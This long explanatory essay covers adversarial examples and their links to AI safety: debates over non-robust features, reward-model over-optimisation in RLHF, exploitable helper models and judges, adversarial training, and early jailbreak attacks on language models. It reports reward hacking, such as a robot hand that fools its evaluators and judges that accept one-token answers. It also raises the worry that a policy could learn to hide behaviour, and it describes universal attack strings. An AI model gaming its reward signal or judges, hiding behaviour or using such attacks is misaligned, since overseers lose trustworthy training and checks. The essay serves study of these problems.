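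The account could also explain transfer, which is hard to explain if adversarial examples are just bugs. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* compares neural networks to hastily written programs that pass their tests but fail elsewhere, and notes that different programs like this would be unlikely to share a bug. Networks that learn from similar data, however, could easily share non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled images. The better a design did on the real test set, the more often adversarial examples made for the original classifier fooled an ordinary network of that design.

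If this is right, perturbations show what a classifier relies on, even if nobody attacks it. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that as long as a model uses non-robust features, an explanation of its decisions that mentions only what people can see will leave out part of what the model is doing.

### Ordinary errors in noise

In January 2019, Ford, Gilmer, Carlini and a fourth Google Brain researcher published a less exotic explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. Classifiers make errors on images with random noise, and the researchers argued that, given how often this happens, small adversarial perturbations are no surprise.

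For a linear classifier, the link is exact. Its decision boundary is a flat surface at some distance d from the image. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, and that part is a normally distributed number with the same standard deviation σ. The error rate μ is the chance that it exceeds d. With Φ as the cumulative normal distribution,

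μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

Suppose 1% of noisy copies cause an error at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image, regardless of the number of pixels. The distance to a typical noisy copy does depend on image size, because it is σ times the square root of the number of values in the image. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that distance is about 5.54. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is.

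Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula for linear models also applies to them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then searched for the nearest error. On several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction for most images. In one ImageNet example, noise made a classifier mistake a panda for a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. When any wrong label counted, the search found a different error much closer, at 0.024. The formula was least accurate for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, whose errors were further away than predicted.

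They also applied a theorem that holds for every classifier, linear or not. If the error rate in noise is μ, below one half, then at least half of the noisy images have an error within a distance of −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ). At σ = 0.1, an error rate of 1% puts that limit at 0.23. Cutting the error rate 10,000-fold, to one in a million, raises the limit only to about 0.48. No defence can exceed this limit without further reducing errors in noise. The theorem covers only images that already contain noise, so for clean images the evidence for the link is experimental.

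Ford and colleagues concluded that researchers working on adversarial examples and those working on natural corruptions, such as noise and blur, had been studying the same thing, and they recommended testing proposed defences on both. This is a better reason than most to care about small perturbations if you doubt that attackers use them, because cameras produce noise even when there is no attacker.

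Does this make non-robust features unnecessary? I think the two accounts mostly answer different questions.

Ford and colleagues calculate how close errors must be to an input, given how poorly a model handles noise. They do not explain why the model handles noise poorly. One possible reason is that it relies on faint patterns, which noise easily obscures.

### The exchange in *Distill*

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the MIT paper, with replies. The overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), reports that Preetum Nakkiran and Gabriel Goh each replicated the experiment with mislabelled images, although both had been sceptical. None of the commenters reported a failed replication. Goh also tested whether the perturbations had added a little visible, robust information about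 the target class, which could have explained the result. He found a small effect when the targets were random, but no evidence of one when they were fixed by class.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrongly labelled images even without the perturbations. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, and it reached 63.1% accuracy on test images. He then used it to label the training images and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered images with the wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the correctly labelled test set. Wallace attributed this to distillation, since a model's mistakes contain information about the model, and a new network can recover some of what the old one had learned.

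The MIT researchers replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) that this was close to their hypothesis. The new model could recover something useful from the old model's mistakes only if those mistakes involved useful features. For example, a half-trained network might label a horse on grass as a frog because it associates green with frogs, and that association helps with real frogs.

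Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, posed a more serious challenge. To avoid any pattern that networks share, he made adversarial examples that fooled one network while ten others, trained for the same task, still gave the right answer. With a max-norm limit of 8/255, his examples fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8%. Standard examples transferred 52.1% of the time.

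He then repeated the mislabelling experiment, moving each image to the next class in the list. A network trained on his examples got only 2.5% of the real test images right and gave 75.9% of them the next class's label, as expected if it had learned from visible content and the perturbations contained nothing useful to learn. Visible content had a strong influence even with standard examples in his max-norm test, where the new network got 23.7% right and gave 40.4% the next class's label.

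Nakkiran also built a task with no non-robust features. Each image was all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A classifier could in principle withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But when a network was trained on 10,000 images until it had memorised nearly all the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to alter its answer on almost every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust classifier, so the weakness here came from overfitting.

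Engstrom and colleagues accepted these results and said they had never meant to deny that adversarial examples can be bugs. They had claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because some adversarial examples exploit patterns that do predict the label. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples did not transfer to other networks and that a new network trained on them learned nothing, as their account would predict. This also counts against distillation as a complete explanation, because his examples too were labelled with the original model's predictions. The main result still holds, although the original title overstated it.

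Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer had a different objection, that non-robust features are a special case of a known problem. Researchers on distributional shift already accepted that models rely on superficial correlations and fail when these change. Hendrycks and Gilmer cited a model that reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet using only the finest detail in each image, which looks plain grey to people. They also warned that adversarial training can do harm, since it had reduced accuracy on images with simulated fog from 85.7% to 55.3%. This qualifies the link Gilmer had helped establish between adversarial examples and noise, because adversarial training helps with fine-grained corruptions like noise but can hurt with smooth ones like fog.

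Engstrom and colleagues agreed that l_p limits cover "a very small subset" of the changes that models should withstand. They defended the focus on features by saying that most researchers had treated sensitivity to noise as a flaw that would disappear as models improved.

As of 2025, researchers had not settled on the features account or any other explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether patterns extracted from classifiers trained on labelled images count as useful features in general. Another explanation, from research on the inner workings of networks, is superposition. A network may represent more features than it has neurons, so features overlap and many small changes can add up to a false signal. Adversarial examples would then be very common but still be bugs.

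### The toy problem

Goodfellow helped make max-norm limits standard, but he never thought they described real attackers. In a lecture he wrote up in June 2018, he called the small-perturbation game a "toy game" and compared it to the fruit fly in biology, which is simple enough to study and might teach something about harder cases.

He explained that the limit on perturbation size, ε, was meant to save on labelling. Researchers would like to test a classifier on every possible image, but people would have to label each one, which is slow and expensive. An image very close to a labelled one can safely be given the same label. So ε should be as large as possible without changing what the picture shows, even if people can notice the perturbation.

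This also guided his choice of norm. Excluding ones, the two closest MNIST digits of different classes in l_2 distance are a four and a nine, 2.83 apart. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moves a digit by 4.8 but leaves it readable, so an l_2 limit large enough to allow the noise would also let an attacker turn that four into that nine. Under the max norm, the noise has a size of 0.3 and the closest digits of different classes are 0.76 apart, so a limit between those values allows the noise but prevents an attacker from turning one digit into another of a different class.

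Goodfellow had hoped that a simple method would solve the toy game and also work on the many images that nobody could cheaply label. By 2018 he was calling the outcome disappointing. The best defences trained directly on the test they would face and did not generalise beyond it. Madry's digit classifier was robust under the max norm but failed against an attack that used the l_1 norm. Defences with mathematical guarantees had the same problem, because each guarantee covered only one norm.

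In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured how far defences generalise. They trained 48 models against eight kinds of attack on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Six of the eight served as unforeseen attacks for models trained under the max norm or l_2: l_1 changes, elastic warping, changes to the compressed JPEG version of an image, and simulated fog, snow and a kind of patterned noise. The attacker controlled details such as the direction of the snow and the brightness of each flake, and light snow chosen this way did more damage than heavy random snow.

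They scored each model against an attack by adding up its accuracy at six strengths of the attack, dividing by the best accuracies that models trained against that same attack had achieved, and multiplying by 100. A score of 100 therefore means that a model does as well as the specialists. These are the results for models trained under the max norm, with ε on the 0-to-255 pixel scale:

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Score against max-norm attacks | Mean score against six unforeseen attacks |
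|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ε = 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ε = 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| ε = 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ε = 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Some protection carried over. Training at ε = 4 tripled the score against unforeseen attacks and lowered clean accuracy by less than three points. But raising ε from 4 to 16 increased the max-norm score by 17 points and reduced the score against unforeseen attacks by almost five, so a researcher who looked only at max-norm results would have chosen the model that did worse against unforeseen attacks. Training under l_2 worked better, with a best mean score of 50.7, but that was still only about half the level of the specialists.

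The argument for studying small perturbations as a toy problem was reasonable when researchers first made it, and it was testable. Kang and colleagues' results show that once a defence has been tuned to the toy problem, progress on it is a poor guide to progress on other problems. The results don't show that other kinds of defence would also fail to generalise.

### A contest with no limit on the perturbation

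The bird-and-bicycle paper proposed replacing the toy game with a contest. Tom Brown, Nicholas Carlini, Chiyuan Zhang, Catherine Olsson and Ian Goodfellow of Google Brain wrote it with Paul Christiano of OpenAI, a co-author of the 2016 accident list. The defender submits a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". The attacker sees the model's code and parameters and may submit any image, provided that every human judge agrees it clearly shows a bird or clearly shows a bicycle. If the model confidently gives the other answer even once, the attack succeeds.

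In the contest, people label each image, so the images no longer need to stay close to a labelled original. The l_p limits were meant to avoid this human labelling.

A model that always abstained could never make a mistake, so Brown and colleagues required each model to correctly classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images. It could abstain on anything else. The first defence to survive 90 days as an official target would win half the prize money, and the other half would go to successful attackers. The organisers first held a warm-up round with three fixed attacks, because they wanted to see defences beat known attacks before opening the full contest.

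Brown and colleagues argued that a model that never makes confident mistakes would protect against deliberate attacks and "also against unintentional accidents", so their reason applies to both sides of the 2016 division between accidents and security. Their examples included a driving system that is wrongly confident nobody is in front of the car, and a home assistant that sends a private message to the wrong person because it misrecognizes the name with high confidence.

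The 2018 paper left the size of the prize undecided and asked for comments on the rules. In early 2019, Goodfellow still wrote of the contest's "eventual winner", and there seems to be no public record of a win since. Even a win would have covered only one task with two classes, chosen because people find it easy. The model was also allowed to abstain whenever an image looked odd, which a moving car often can't do.

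### Models that change after deployment

Machine learning normally assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data and are independent of one another. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, argued that research on adversarial examples had dropped the assumption of a common distribution but kept independence. It still assumed that the attacker receives a new random image each time, but a real attacker can find one mistake and repeat it.

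Suppose a classifier has an ordinary error rate r and the attacker may submit m inputs. As in the test set attack, she finds a mistake after 1/r tries on average, but she then submits that input for the rest of her turns. The share of errors is about

(m − 1/r) / m

With r = 2% and m = 10,000, she finds a mistake after about 50 tries and causes errors about 99.5% of the time. To limit that to 5%, the designers would have to cut the ordinary error rate to roughly one in 10,000, which may be impossible on tasks where some inputs are truly ambiguous.

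Random answers don't solve the problem either. If a model picks its label at random according to fixed probabilities, the attacker can look for an input that the model mislabels more than half the time and submit it repeatedly.

Goodfellow therefore proposed models that keep changing while in use. His simplest example stores every input it has seen and abstains when one is repeated. The attacker then has to find a new mistake every time, so her success rate falls to r or lower. He presented this only as a demonstration. The model would also abstain on legitimate repeats, such as one email sent to two people, and an attacker could evade it by changing each copy slightly. An attacker with her own copy of the model could also collect thousands of different mistakes in advance and submit each one once.

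He expected a practical defence to combine a changing model with other measures, such as limiting the number of queries, abstaining on doubtful inputs and asking humans for labels. How much this matters depends on how easily an attacker can keep trying. Someone testing patterned glasses at a guarded face recognition gate risks arrest with each attempt, but someone trying to get a fake image past a detector can upload as many candidates as they like from anonymous accounts.

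## Can adversarial inputs cause accidents when nobody is attacking?

Yes, training can find inputs that fool a model without anyone intending it. Training a system to maximise a learned reward favours outputs the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. In experiments on language models, the reward model's score kept rising after real quality had begun to fall. The outputs that cause this exploit the same kind of weakness as adversarial examples, though strictly speaking they are not adversarial examples, because no attacker designed them. Researchers disagree about whether this could lead to anything worse than a bad product.

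### How training does an attacker's work

The usual way to train a language model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. The language model, called the policy, then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Let r(x, y) be the true quality of answer y to prompt x, and let r̂(x, y) be the reward model's score.

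An attacker with a small-perturbation limit solves this problem:

maximise over δ the loss L(x + δ, correct label), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

RLHF, in its usual idealised form, solves this one:

maximise over policies π the average of r̂(x, y), with y drawn from π, subject to KL(π, π_0) ≤ K

Here π_0 is the policy before this training, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in nats how far the new policy's answers have moved from π_0's. Both problems involve increasing a number computed by a neural network, but they differ in several ways.

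Training changes the policy that produces all the answers, whereas an attacker changes only one input. The effects of a reward model flaw exploited during training can therefore spread to answers on many prompts.

An attacker is trying to cause an error, while training against a reward model only selects for a high score. If the score is r̂ = r + e, where r is the answer's true quality and e is the reward model's error, an answer can score well because it is good or because it is overrated. Early in training, much of the increase in score may come from better answers.

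An attacker with full access to a classifier can follow its gradient. A reinforcement learning algorithm usually receives only the classifier's scores, as a black-box attacker does, but it can query the classifier a huge number of times without being cut off.

The last difference is in the limits. A small ε keeps an altered image close enough to the original for the same label to apply. K limits how much more likely the policy can make unusual answers, regardless of their quality. If the old policy gave some answer with probability q, a policy that always gives it has a divergence of −ln q. With K set to 10 nats, the policy can therefore always give an answer that used to appear once in 22,000 tries, even if it is nonsense.

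### The robot hand

Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2016 list, were soon working on learned rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using a reward model learned from people's choices between pairs of short clips. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model had to predict the reward for the rest.

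OpenAI's announcement *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour. It also reports a failure in which a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

The robot hand fooled the human evaluators rather than the reward model, though the example is often used to illustrate reward hacking. Even a perfectly robust reward model would have learned to predict the evaluators' mistaken approval. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth. The example shows that training can find such tricks, but OpenAI did not say how often they occurred, so it is not evidence that they are common.

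### What happens when a policy over-optimises a reward model

To find out how quickly real quality falls behind the score, researchers need to know the real quality of many answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the cost of asking people by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

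They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy unchanged: it generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Its divergence from the original policy is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

With d as the square root of KL, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

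The α term describes the improvement, and the β term describes the damage that builds up as optimisation continues. The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance, or four times the KL, the gain is back to zero.

Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.2, values invented for this example. The gains, in standard deviations of the gold score, are then:

| Answers per prompt (n) | KL in nats | d | Gain in gold score |
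|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these numbers, picking the best of 60,000 answers gives a slightly worse result than picking the best of 100. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions were still accurate when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

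Random errors in the proxy cannot explain the fall. If errors and quality are independent and normally distributed with the same variance, an answer that scores 4 above average is on average only 2 better than average, because the other 2 points are luck. Answers with higher scores are still better on average.

For quality to fall, the errors must get worse as the answers become more unusual. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model that has learned from its training data that longer answers are better. Optimisation then makes answers longer, well past the point where length helps. The researchers think this kind of failure mostly explains β. They found that β fell smoothly as reward models grew, which they read as improved robustness.

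When a reward model overrates very long answers, the failure looks more like distributional shift than like an image with imperceptible changes. However, the policy itself causes this shift by moving towards the answers the reward model overrates. In the earlier table of shifts and attacks, the failure belongs with the cases where the inputs depend on the model and nobody intends harm.

Some of the other results are reassuring. A policy with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion. It reached its best gold score at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. But Gao and colleagues did not expect any of their models to be able to deliberately manipulate a reward model, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that can. The gold model was also only a stand-in for human labelers, so the experiment could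 not detect cases like the robot hand, where the labels themselves are wrong.

### Does more data help?

More human comparisons make a reward model harder to over-optimise, but recent evidence suggests that the benefit grows very slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with between 0.6 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and looked for the best gold score that any amount of optimisation could reach.

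They started from a simple mathematical model in which every possible answer has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a fraction p of these answers relevant. However cleverly a policy uses the comparisons, its average gain is then at most

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

A larger divergence budget K eventually stops helping unless the designers also collect more comparisons. The budget should grow only with the logarithm of M.

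In the experiments, the best gain grew linearly with √ln M. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a linear fit in M. A linear fit in ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, 500-fold from 600 to 300,000 raises √ln M only from 2.5 to 3.6. Doubling √ln M from 2.5 would require about 130 billion comparisons.

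The mathematical model contains nothing adversarial. Comparisons provide no information about answers outside the dataset, and the policy runs out of evidence about which answers are good. The mathematical model's close fit suggests that much over-optimisation may come from ordinary gaps in the reward model's information. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy rather than training one with reinforcement learning, and they did not test human preferences.

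Another case looks more like an adversarial example. Some developers use a general language model to judge whether an answer matches a reference solution. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that such judges often accepted answers with no content, such as a single colon or the words "Thought process:". They had noticed the problem when a training run collapsed and the model being trained began to produce little more than openings like these. No attacker was involved, but anyone who learned of these strings could use them in an attack.

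### FAR.AI's argument about helper models

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* extends the problem from reward models to all the helper models that alignment methods use to train or check a main system. If the main system can exploit a helper model, it may learn something its designers did not want or pass a check it should have failed.

FAR.AI's researchers rated five families of methods by whether the main system would be able to exploit its helper and whether it would have an incentive to:

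| Method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward, including RLHF | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge another system's work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
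| Auditing tools, such as adversarial testing | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The ratings were described as subjective. The incentive to exploit the helper is highest when the helper's output is the training signal, because exploiting it then counts as success. Imitation is safer because the system gains nothing by departing from the examples, but it is limited to about human performance.

In the fourth method, a model that imitates people answers harder questions by consulting copies of itself, and a new model learns to imitate the combined result. The copies have a lot of information about one another's weaknesses but also a reason to avoid questions that would trigger those weaknesses. The main system gets no direct reward for fooling an auditing tool, but some pressure to fool it returns if designers keep adjusting and retraining the system until it passes.

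The argument depends on helpers staying vulnerable as AI improves. FAR.AI's evidence included attacks that beat superhuman Go programs, which suggest that strong ordinary performance does not guarantee robustness. In March 2023, its researchers gave a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before transformative AI, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never would be. They would count it as solved if nobody could practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, even if someone could still trick the system into a bad trade.

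### Replies to the argument

One critic replied that RLHF doesn't need a robust reward model as long as people keep giving feedback. When the policy finds an answer that the reward model overrates, people mark it down, and the reward model learns from the correction. The reward model only has to be accurate about the answers that the current policy gives. On this view, poor robustness just means that training needs more human labels, and larger models had been learning from fewer labels.

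Gao and colleagues had derived a formula that partly supports this reply. Suppose the designers divide a reinforcement learning run of total distance d into k equal stages and retrain the reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Retraining in k stages adds βd ln k compared with a single run. Retraining slows the damage that β describes, but each doubling of the number of stages adds the same amount, so each extra stage adds less than the one before. The researchers did not test the formula and expected it to fail when the stages became too short.

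FAR.AI answered that the number of labels could matter a great deal, because it might grow exponentially if people have to correct most of the reward model's errors one by one. Ordinary adversarial training also corrects errors as it finds them, and it has left models vulnerable. The policy might also find new flaws faster than people can label them.

The critic also doubted that exploiting a reward model was dangerous, arguing that a policy that produces nonsense the reward model overrates is a worse product, so companies have a strong commercial reason to notice and fix it. This is a good reply to the evidence from language models so far, where the typical failure is a bad answer. FAR.AI's side worried that if training rewards harmful behaviour for a while before the fix, the policy may acquire a tendency that later corrections fail to remove. Those corrections might even teach the policy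 to hide the behaviour better. That is possible, but none of the over-optimisation experiments tested it.

Another reply was to drop the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, trains the policy on people's comparisons in a single step. The critic thought this should remove the problem for basic RLHF, while FAR.AI's side suspected that it would only make the problem less visible. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) supports that suspicion. Policies trained with such methods also got worse when optimised too far, and the curve that Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning fitted these results well. The study measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policies' answers, so this measure also relied on a model.

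Designers can also stop training early. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on divergence had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. FAR.AI's researchers accepted that such limits help, and one of them thought a strengthened form of RLHF might well be enough. But these limits work by keeping the policy close to a model trained on human text. A company that wants a system to do things no person can will have to train it for longer, and may not be able to afford fresh human feedback throughout.

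*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* favours methods that can tolerate a flawed overseer. It suggests, for example, resetting the main system to an earlier version whenever the overseer improves, then training it again. If the old overseer had been fooled, the main system would not keep what it had learned from the mistake. If the retrained system behaves very differently, the difference may reveal which flaw in the overseer the first one had exploited.

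### Training against worst-case inputs

Adversarial inputs might also help prevent accidents. Suppose a system makes a catastrophic mistake on one input in a million. A training set of 100,000 random inputs has only about a 10% chance of containing such an input, so the system may never learn to avoid the mistake. If it then handles ten million inputs a day, it will make the mistake about ten times a day.

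Some safety researchers have therefore proposed adversarial training on such inputs, with a person or another model searching for them. In symbols, the designers choose the parameters θ to minimise

average loss + λ × (the highest chance of catastrophe on any input)

where λ sets how much they care about the worst case. Unlike the standard small-perturbation game, this allows any input that the system could meet, however different it is from the training data. It also ignores harmless errors. FAR.AI's researchers gave the example of a car that circles the block when it sees certain stickers, which is annoying but much better than crashing.

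Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the idea using a harmless substitute for catastrophe in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, 2022). One language model wrote continuations of stories, and a classifier had to reject any in which somebody got hurt. Redwood hired people to write passages with injuries that the classifier would miss, sometimes with a software tool that helped them find effective changes, and retrained the classifier on the results.

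The retrained classifier was harder to fool. The average time people needed to find a new failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The researchers could also make the filter very strict without much reducing the quality of the stories.

But people could still beat the classifier in under an hour, so it was far from a system that never fails. Its performance on ordinary stories did not change. The experiment therefore showed that adversarial training helps against people who are searching for failures, but gave no evidence that it prevents the rare failures that happen without an attacker.

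The method also needs someone to recognise a catastrophe. People can easily tell whether a character in a story gets hurt, but they may not be able to tell whether a complicated plan is dangerous. An unfamiliar plan is not an altered copy of something already labelled, so a person has to label it, and a plan that fools the system may also fool that person.

A further risk is that training against a particular search only hides failures from that search, as happened with gradient masking in image classifiers.

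### Would learned human values have adversarial examples?

The same disagreement arises over a more ambitious design. Suppose designers train a model to judge how good an outcome is by human standards, then build a powerful system to bring about the outcomes the model rates highest. Would that system find outcomes that the model rates highly but people would hate?

Pessimists expect adversarial inputs to cause accidents even when nobody is attacking. A model can be right about practically every situation that occurs naturally but wrong about a few strange ones. An ordinary user would never encounter these, but a system that searches an enormous number of possibilities for the highest score is likely to. In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named the difficulty of making machine learning robust as one of his two critical disagreements with Paul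 Christiano. He doubted that gradient descent could learn a complicated boundary faithfully from human-labelled examples.

Christiano thought that adversarial training would probably solve the problem of adversarial examples for image classifiers, given a large enough model and enough data. He expected that classifying every slightly altered image correctly would take a bigger model than classifying most natural images correctly, but he saw no more fundamental obstacle.

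Later work gives him some support. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo trained image classifiers to resist changes of up to 10 in l_2 distance, then attacked them with changes of up to 30. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130. The altered images changed people's judgements when shown for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size did not. The robust classifiers had evidently learned boundaries much closer to human ones.

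The result also gives pessimists some evidence, because the attack worked on the people too. If human judgement has similar weak points, a model that copies it perfectly will have them too.

Another optimistic argument is that image generators learn the details of a face, such as nostrils, from examples, so perhaps a model can learn the details of what people value in the same way. This would address an earlier fear that a designer who tried to specify human values would leave out something essential.

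However, drawing a typical face is a different task from finding the highest-scoring one. Suppose that only one in 10^100 sequences of button presses gets past the first stage of a video game. A million random sequences will almost certainly include none that do, so a model trained on them would have no data about the later stages, which it would need to produce a very high-scoring sequence. Generators are reliable when people ask for something like the training data, but the pessimists worry about systems that search far beyond it.

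A search for high scores will favour situations where the value model is confident and wrong over situations where it is uncertain. This is a problem for some optimists' proposal that the value model need not be perfect if the system can recognise when it is unsure and ask a person. A model could be well calibrated on ordinary inputs, giving 90% confidence to answers that are right 90% of the time, and still be badly overconfident about the inputs that the search selects.

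Others would limit the search itself. A quantiliser, for example, picks at random from the top-scoring fraction of the actions that a trusted policy, such as an imitation of a person, might take. If it picks from the top 1%, no action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. A disastrous action that a person would take once in a billion tries then has a chance of at most one in ten million. Designers can choose a smaller fraction to get better results, but this weakens the protection proportionally.

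## Are attacks on language models the same problem?

Attacks on language models are partly the same problem as the earlier attacks on classifiers. Much the same kind of search finds inputs that defeat a model's training, and those inputs often work on other models too. But the attacker no longer has to keep her changes small, and she can often write an attack in plain language instead of searching for one. The two main kinds of attack are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party places instructions in text or images that the model processes for its user, such as a web page or an email.

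### Early attacks on text

The small-perturbation approach does not suit text, because changing one word of a sentence can reverse its meaning, whereas a slightly altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, therefore added to the original text instead of changing it. They used SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which the answer is always a phrase from the paragraph. They ended each paragraph with a new sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it.

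One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. A model correctly answered John Elway, but it answered Jeff Dean when the paragraph it was given ended with an invented sentence about a Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV".

A program drafted the extra sentences, crowdworkers corrected the grammar, and the attack used whichever of up to five versions lowered the score most. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures how far an answer overlaps with the right one, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. People's scores also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but partly because taking the worst of up to five tries also picks up ordinary human mistakes. With one added sentence chosen at random, people lost only 3.4 points, while the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely lost about 32.

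They described this as the opposite of the fault in image classifiers, which are oversensitive because they treat two pictures with the same meaning as different. The reading models were "overstable", because they treated two sentences with different meanings as the same.

Two years later, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used gradients to look for short strings that would work on any input. In one task they attacked, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first. When they put the word "nobody" in front of the second sentence, accuracy on pairs where that sentence had originally followed fell from about 90% to 0.5% or less for three models, one of which they had not used in the search. The word exploited a bias in the training data, where certain words tend to go with certain answers.

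Adding "nobody" can also change a sentence's meaning, so some of those answers may not be mistakes. The researchers' test on film reviews avoids this problem because they excluded words that express an opinion. Adding three unrelated words still cut a model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

Wallace and colleagues also found a string that made the language model GPT-2 produce racist text, and the same string worked on a version about three times larger. The attack counted as a success because the output was offensive, since there was no correct label for the model to miss. Most later attacks on language models have had a similar goal.

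### Models trained to refuse

By 2023, developers were training chatbots to refuse harmful requests. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked whether this training would still work against someone searching for the worst possible input. They first tried two existing text attacks. Each could add up to 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a conversation, and to succeed it had to make the model produce a particular toxic phrase. The better attack succeeded up to 84% of the time on GPT-2, which had no safety training, but at most 8% of the time on Vicuna, an open chatbot whose training discouraged toxic output.

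The attacks failed against Vicuna either because it was robust or because they were weak. To find out which, Carlini and colleagues tested the attacks on problems they knew had a solution. They used brute force to find inputs that made GPT-2 produce very unlikely outputs, then had each attack search for any input that produced the same output. The better attack solved 11.1% of these problems, and only 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Its failure against Vicuna was therefore weak evidence that Vicuna was robust.

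They then attacked open models that accept images as well as text. Pixels can change by tiny amounts, so the usual gradient method works on them. It made every model produce the chosen toxic text in every trial. Some of these models generated their answers with Vicuna, which had resisted the text attacks. The researchers conjectured that a better text attack would succeed too.

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) searched for a string that a user could add to a harmful request to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. A model that began this way usually went on to comply. They used gradients to find promising changes to the string, then tested them. They wanted one string that would work on many requests and, in some runs, on several models at once.

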